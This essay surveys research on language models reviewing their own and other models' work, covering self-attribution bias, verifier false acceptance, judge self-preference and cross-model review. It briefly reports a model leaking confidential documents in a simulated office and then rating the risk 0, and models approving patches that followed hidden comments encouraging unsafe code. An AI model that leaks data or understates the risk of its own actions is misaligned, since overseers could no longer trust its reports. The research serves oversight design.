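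GPT-5 had become more generous to its own patches and worse at telling the good ones from the bad. It raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones. In an invented example, a model in a fresh context rates two failing patches 3 and 5, and two passing patches 7 and 9. If it then adds four points to each failing patch and one to each passing patch, the failing patches are rated 7 and 9 and the passing ones 8 and 10. Before this change, a developer who approves everything rated 8 or above would have rejected one passing patch but approved no failing ones. Now she would approve the failing patch rated 9.

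The researchers found similar shifts in judgements of risk. In one setting, they hid comments in a program's files that encouraged unsafe code, and kept the patches in which a model had followed them. A model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. It rated the risk of some of these disclosures 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 right after making them. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

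Stating who wrote the patch made little difference to the ratings. The researchers kept the patch in the user's message and either attributed it to the rating model, attributed it to another model, or didn't name an author. Each model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

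A fresh context therefore seems to be the simplest remedy for this bias. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that a new session also removes the trigger for Tsui's blind spot, though the study didn't measure the blind spot directly. Asking for a rating in the same conversation takes less computation, because the program can reuse its work on the earlier text. Developers may also miss the drop in performance if they test the reviewing model on another model's patches, where its AUROC may be 0.99, and then use it on its own patches, where the figure is nearer 0.9.

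The tests by Khullar and colleagues were short and fairly simple, with few turns. The bias might be larger or smaller after hours of work with a coding tool, when the program has had to shorten the conversation.

### Inserted errors and the model's own

These results are hard to reconcile. Tsui inserted errors into models' own turns, and the models usually failed to correct them even though they hadn't written them. In the code tests by Khullar and colleagues, the bias was much weaker or absent when another model had written the patch, even if the patch appeared in the rating model's own turn.

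Part of the difference may be that nobody asked Tsui's models to check anything, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. A model that checks only when prompted will do badly without such a request and could do well with one. This fits the findings of Chen and colleagues, whose models mostly got the right answer once asked to audit their working.

The models differed too. Tsui found the blind spot in models that don't reason before answering, but little of it in those that do. Several of the models in the code tests, including GPT-5, were reasoning models. The failure to stop and correct a reply in progress may be disappearing as developers train models differently, while models' favourable rating of their own finished work remains.

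Whether the model really wrote the text may also matter in itself. Khullar and colleagues suspect that a model somehow recognises its own answers. But GPT-5 could have recognised its patches just as easily in a fresh context, where it rated them accurately. The bias seems to require both a text that the model would write and a conversation in which the model has just presented it. This doesn't always hold, because the researchers saw some bias in computer-use scenarios that none of the models had produced. The effect on essays written by others varied in direction, and seven of the ten models became more critical on average when the essay appeared in their own turn.

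Tsui also tested three small models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, so their accuracy in their own turn was zero by definition. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of these successes may just be chance, since a model that gets a problem wrong once will sometimes get it right on another try. The remaining 90% or so may be errors that the models couldn't catch in either turn, like the analyst's misunderstanding of returns.

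GPT-5's nearly perfect ratings in a fresh context seem more encouraging, but it is a far stronger model, and rating a patch takes less than correcting it. A model can suspect that a patch is wrong and rate it 3 out of 10 without knowing how to fix it, whereas Tsui counted an error as caught only if the model reached the right answer.

A better test would take a model's own errors, other models' errors and correct answers, put each in both the model's own turn and someone else's, and ask the same question every time. This would show how much of the effect comes from position, how much from authorship, and whether models also reject more correct work when someone else seems to have written it. No published study appears to have done all of this.

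As of October 2026, there also seems to be no published experiment that moves the same text between turns in a model released since the middle of the year. The closest recent evidence comes from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write code and then review their own drafts. GPT-5.5 benefited from the review, but Claude gained little. Claude had probably found most of the errors it could find while drafting, since it spent 86 seconds per task on its drafts and GPT-5.5 spent 39. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer drafting from any bias towards the model's own turn.

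### Changing the words as the model writes them

In experiments on choice blindness, people defended choices they hadn't made. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, ran a similar test on 19 openly available models as they answered simple factual questions. Every time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model answered 100 questions with each of 101 replacement words, for a total of 10,100 trials.

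Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of the replies remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% said that one word had been substituted for another. When asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. Others blamed a typing error by the user, apologised for a slip they hadn't made, or claimed they had been trying to be playful.

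These invented excuses resemble the reasons people gave for choosing a photograph they had turned down. But a model cannot see the program that alters its words. A person who found "scarf" in her own draft would also reasonably assume she had made a slip, because people rarely tamper with each other's drafts. The low rate of replies that mention a substitution is therefore weak evidence about whether models can monitor themselves.

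The share that remarked on the odd word at all is more informative, and it was below 15% for 14 of the 19 models. After a swap, all 19 assigned lower probabilities to their own next words, which shows that the altered word affected what they wrote even when they didn't comment on it. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixed on the odd word. Some of this was unavoidable, because the program kept replacing "the" as the model tried to recover.

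Cetoli didn't test the largest commercial models, and used three language models instead of people to judge the replies. The questions deliberately didn't ask the models to look for errors, because models tend to say yes when asked whether they have detected tampering. The results therefore cover the models' unprompted remarks, not the limits of their ability.

### Labels and conversations

People judged their own arguments and ratings more strictly when researchers attributed them to a stranger or an algorithm. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, stating in writing who the author was had almost no effect on models, but the layout of the conversation had a large effect.

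One possible reason is that putting a patch in the model's own turn does more than identify its author. It also makes the patch an answer the model has already given to the user, and agreeing with it keeps the conversation consistent. The swapped arguments similarly left open whether people go easy on their own work because it is theirs or because they agree with it. But if consistency were the whole explanation, models should have been just as lenient toward another model's patch in the same position.

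Models don't always scrutinize a claim attributed to someone else, just as the people in Mata and colleagues' studies didn't always. When Chen and colleagues presented a false step as a note in the system's memory, Qwen2.5-72B adopted it in only 3% of cases. When they added a sentence telling the model to treat the note as true and not verify it, the model adopted the step in 70% of cases.

A model can start a new session immediately, whereas the analyst has to wait for her memory of a report to fade. But the new session runs the same model. If the model subtracted the wrong returns because it didn't know how her company counts them, it will probably approve the wrong figure in the new session too, unless she also pastes in the company's rule.

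## Language models: judging their own answers and other models' answers

Researchers can test how much it matters that a new session runs the same model by giving a model its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers, without saying which model wrote each one.

### Wrong answers about medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran this test on six openly available models that can read both images and text. Each model answered questions about medical images, such as what part of the body a scan shows, drawn from five published collections. Then, in a fresh context, the same model received the image, the question and its own answer, and had to label the answer correct or incorrect. A model in this role is a *verifier*, and the share of wrong answers it labels correct is its *false acceptance rate*.

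On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, a detection rate of 29%. In the paper's comparison of checking methods, where the average false acceptance rate is slightly higher, they accepted about 84% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.4, lower than for the people who judged the swapped logic arguments, though the tasks have little in common.

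These models are small by current standards, and medical images seem to be unusually hard to check. When the researchers ran five models on samples of medical and everyday images, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones. So we can't infer from the 71% how often a leading commercial model would approve a wrong sales figure.

### Accepting one's own errors

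A verifier might have a high false acceptance rate only because it approves nearly everything. To test whether authorship mattered, Jin and colleagues had all six verifiers judge all 20,394 wrong answers, for a total of 122,364 judgements. They hid which model had written each answer. Their analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and in how easy each model's errors were to accept.

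All six verifiers still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. The researchers express the difference as an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a verifier accepts its own errors divided by the odds that it accepts comparable errors by other models. The odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. The ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma.

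If a verifier has a 60% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer (odds of 1.5), an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean a 78% chance of accepting a comparable error of its own (odds of about 3.5). An odds ratio of 8.53 would mean a 93% chance.

The verifiers might also have been more lenient towards all their own answers, including the right ones. In a test on 1,200 answers, half of them right, the verifiers accepted their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often. Leniency does no harm when the answer is right, so the main concern is the extra 7 points on wrong answers. The confidence interval for this difference ran from 2 to 12 points, and much of the average came from one model, Gemma 4, whose difference was 26 points. For two of the six models, the difference was slightly negative.

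A fresh context largely removed self-attribution bias in the code tests, but not the bias towards a model's own errors in the medical tests. The medical verifiers had no conversation to stay consistent with and no label to go by, so some difference in the answers themselves must have affected their judgments. Jin and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism. The verifier may misread the image just as it did when answering, or it may find its own phrasing more convincing.

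### Solving the question again

Hiding a proposed answer from a verifier can keep the verifier from being swayed by it. The model solves the question again from scratch, and the answer passes if the two attempts agree. Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, and in 79.0% of cases the second attempt gave the same error or a compatible one. They later re-marked 1,503 of these second attempts more strictly. Of these, 8.3% were right, 75.7% repeated the error, and 16.0% gave a different wrong answer or one that was hard to classify.

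Verifiers that solved the question again and compared the answers accepted about 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so agreement between the two attempts was poor evidence that the answer was right. They did worse than verifiers that judged the proposed answer directly, because a model usually gives the same answer again whether or not it is right.

The verifiers' verdicts also depended little on which image they saw. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one they could find in the same collection, verifiers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70% of the right ones. The verifiers may still have used the images, since a very similar scan may show the same disease.

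Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the model something narrower to check. Suppose the model answers that a shadow is in the left lung, then answers the right lung on a second attempt. Their method turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the shadow is on. A new session gets the image and this question, but neither answer, and describes what the image shows. Another session reads that description and chooses between the two answers without being told which came first, and the original answer passes only if it is chosen.

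The method reduced the false acceptance rate from about 73% to 40%, but the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 84% to 62%. By the rough calculation used above, d′ rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The method therefore made the verifiers somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much of the fall in false acceptance happened because they became stricter with all answers.

Lenient verifiers can do more harm when developers feed their verdicts back to the model. When Jin and colleagues had each model answer, check and revise over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the collection, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the verifier, while only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right. With the narrower check, accuracy stayed at about 41%, so better checking prevented the decline but did not improve the answers.

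### How much a verifier adds

The false acceptance rate alone doesn't show how useful a verifier is, because that also depends on how often the answers are right to begin with. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure it by *verifier gain*. They call the model that answers the questions the *solver*, and define

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If 60% of a solver's answers are right and 80% of those the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 20 points.

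In an invented example, a solver that is right 60% of the time gives 100 answers. Two verifiers each accept 95% of the right answers, but one accepts 71% of the wrong answers and the other accepts 35%.

| False acceptance rate | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 57 | 28.4 | 67% | 7 points |
| 35% | 57 | 14 | 80% | 20 points |

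Both verifiers treat right answers in the same way, but the one that halves the false acceptance rate nearly triples the gain.

In practice, a program can make the solver retry until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues treat the verifier gain as the most that this procedure can achieve, because retrying helps only if the solver sometimes gets the question right. If the solver in the example always fails the same 40 questions, the verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer to each of them, and accuracy will stay at 60%. The verifier would still be useful if the program could leave a question unanswered after a few rejections.

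They checked the measure by running the full procedure with 144 pairings of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a larger verifier gain improved more in practice, and verifier gain matched actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

### Verifiers from the same family and from others

Lu and colleagues tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school maths, and questions about science and social science. Their main results come from the 21 models that developers had trained further to follow instructions or reason. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, a little more when it checked those of another model from the same family, and most when it checked those of a model from a different family. The study counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from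 the same developer.

The models that were best at solving problems gained least from checking themselves. The researchers suspect that these models had already checked their work while solving, so a second check by the same model would find little. Phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

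For the 12 models whose solutions were compared, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to the solver's. Across families, more similar pairs also had smaller gains.

The gains also depended on the kind of problem, and were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than for questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, which is far easier than filling it in. Checking the answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as answering it. The medical questions are probably more like the factual ones, since a model that can't recognise a finding when answering will have the same trouble when checking.

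The comparison between families may be skewed, because a strong model checking other families mostly sees answers from weaker models. Those answers leave more room for improvement than its own and may contain more obvious errors. If that explains part of the difference, a strong model's small gain from checking itself doesn't show that it goes easy on its own work.

### Errors by stronger models are harder to find

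Errors by stronger models seem to be harder to find. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by three commercial models to recent problems from maths olympiads and similar competitions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The researchers then had 29 verifiers, including the three models that had written the solutions, mark the same steps.

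All three of these models most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors. This suggests that those errors were probably hard to find, not that Gemini was lenient towards its own work. An experiment with Gemini as the only verifier could not have separated these explanations, because its own solutions and the other models' contained different errors.

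There was some sign that models were partial to their own correct work. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often than other models', though the difference was smaller.

Weak verifiers failed in a simpler way, by marking nearly every step as correct. This affects another of Pandit and colleagues' findings, that verifying is usually easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model got right as a solver with the share it judged accurately as a verifier, and the second was usually higher. But a verifier that approves every step is accurate on exactly the steps the solver got right, so the two scores are equal. A model therefore needs only a little ability to spot errors to score higher at verifying than at solving.

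### Preferring one's own answer

A *judge* is a model that picks the better of two answers, and often it wrote one of them itself. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Much of the research on it goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reports that models in that study rated their own summaries above others' even when people saw no difference between them. It also reports that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training, and that training models to recognise their own text made their self-preference stronger.

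This suggests that judges favour an answer because they recognise it as their own. Barkhordar and Thapa tested this explanation on short programs. They showed each judge two solutions to the same problem without saying who wrote them and asked which was better. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Claude's solutions may have been better, so the researchers gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which chose Claude's solution 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Claude therefore chose its own solution about 11 percentage points more often than the other judges did. The gap was the same size when both programs passed their tests or both failed.

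Much of the preference came from style. Claude usually includes a short description of what its code does, and when only one of two programs had one, Claude chose that program 84% of the time. It also favoured documented programs when neither was its own. The researchers then removed descriptions, comments and type labels, and renamed the variables, so that the programs looked alike but still worked. On the 184 pairs that still differed, Claude chose its own program 47.8% of the time, and the other two judges chose it 48.9% and 43.5% of the time. The remaining gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

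The models couldn't reliably recognise their own programs, either. Asked whether they had written a given program, five models scored between 49% and 58%, where 50% is guessing. The score averages the share of its own programs a model claimed and the share of others' programs it correctly said it hadn't written, so always answering "no" scores 50%. GPT-5 never claimed a program in 1,668 attempts. When asked to pick their own program from a pair, most models tended to choose the longer one.

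Only Claude clearly preferred its own solutions in these comparisons. All three judges chose GPT-5's solutions over DeepSeek's about 71% of the time, and DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pair. Most of the judges were small or fast models, and their programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so the results may not hold for stronger judges or longer work.

Models also show self-preference when judging answers to everyday questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models on a ten-point scale, and treated answers scored within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. They then asked judges to choose between their own answer and an equally good one by another model. To account for each judge's general tastes, they compared these choices with the judge's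 choices between answers it hadn't written. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Asking judges to compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The measure depends on whether GPT-5 and Gemini can identify equally good answers. Three human experts agreed with them on about 80% of cases chosen to be close. But if a judge values something that the two scoring models overlook, and writes its own answers to include it, the judge will look biased even if it only has different standards.

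The swapped logic arguments left two possible explanations, ownership and agreement. Models' self-preference in the programming study looks more like agreement, since a judge that prefers documented programs will write them and then rate them highly. A judge with the same preference will rate a documented program just as highly, whoever wrote it.

### Adding a reviewer from another developer

If a model reviews its own work with the same blind spots and tastes it had when writing it, a model from another developer may be a better reviewer. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Separate sessions of the same model planted five errors in each piece, and reviewers listed the problems they found.

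Song first compared Claude's reviews in the original session with its reviews in a new one. He scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its objections that match a planted error. The new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. His earlier paper on the same reviews, *Cross-Context Review*, first reported a clear advantage for the new session, but he withdrew that claim in the second version. After the correction, a review in a new session still did better than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

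A single review by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, scored 32.3%, which wasn't reliably better than Claude's 28.6% either. Song got different results by combining reviews.

| Reviews, each in a new session | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

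A pair of reviews from two different models found 14 percentage points more of the errors than a pair from Claude alone. That gap comes from one of the better combinations of runs, but even the worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, more than the best Claude pair.

But GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so the gain might come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair should therefore be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That difference, about 4 percentage points, could be due to chance.

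Models from other developers also raise different false alarms. Song sorted these models' objections that didn't match a planted error, and attributed 9.4% of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. For example, a model that learned only about an old version of an accounting program might tell an analyst that a feature in the new version doesn't exist.

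This is a single-author preprint, and Song reports serious problems with the data. He discarded one run of reviews because most of their text also appeared in the script that wrote the results files, and he has no raw output for any of the Claude reviews. A program matched objections to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Most of the reviews were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the headline run were in English, and the program may have missed some of the errors they caught. That would understate Claude's performance and exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

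### Errors that different models share

Models from different developers still miss many of the same errors. In Song's headline run, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors. They would have found about 96 if they had missed errors independently, so the covariance in the formula for shared errors was about 7 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues studied such overlap on a much larger scale in 2025, according to Song's account. They compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so as models improve, they may become less useful for catching each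 other's remaining errors.

Models would agree on some wrong answers even if they had nothing special in common, because a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer. People also tend to fall for the same wrong answers, as they do with the bat-and-ball problem. Two models that learned from much the same text tend to approve each other's mistakes, as do two colleagues trained by the same person.

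Two sessions of the same model have much more in common than two colleagues, who have usually had different teachers, jobs and mistakes to learn from even if they work in the same office. The sessions have identical training and differ only in the text they are given and in the randomness of their word choice. A second session is therefore more like an analyst rereading her own report with no memory of writing it than like a colleague.

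Pandit and colleagues found that such repetition can add little. They had gpt-oss-20B mark maths solutions 32 times with little time to reason, and majority votes of 4 to 16 of these markings were hardly better than a single marking. Letting the model reason for longer before marking the steps once raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100. The researchers' explanation is that steps have to be checked one after another, so repeating a rushed check doesn't help. The small gain from voting is also what we would expect if most of a model's errors are persistent, like the personal biases in the casino competitions.

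No published study appears to have given the same work to copies of one model and to pairs of human colleagues, so nobody knows how much larger the overlap is for models. In Song's data, two sessions of one model shared 52% to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of models from different developers. These figures are only a rough guide because they also depend on how many errors each reviewer finds. They suggest that a reviewer from another developer adds something, but much less than an independent one would.
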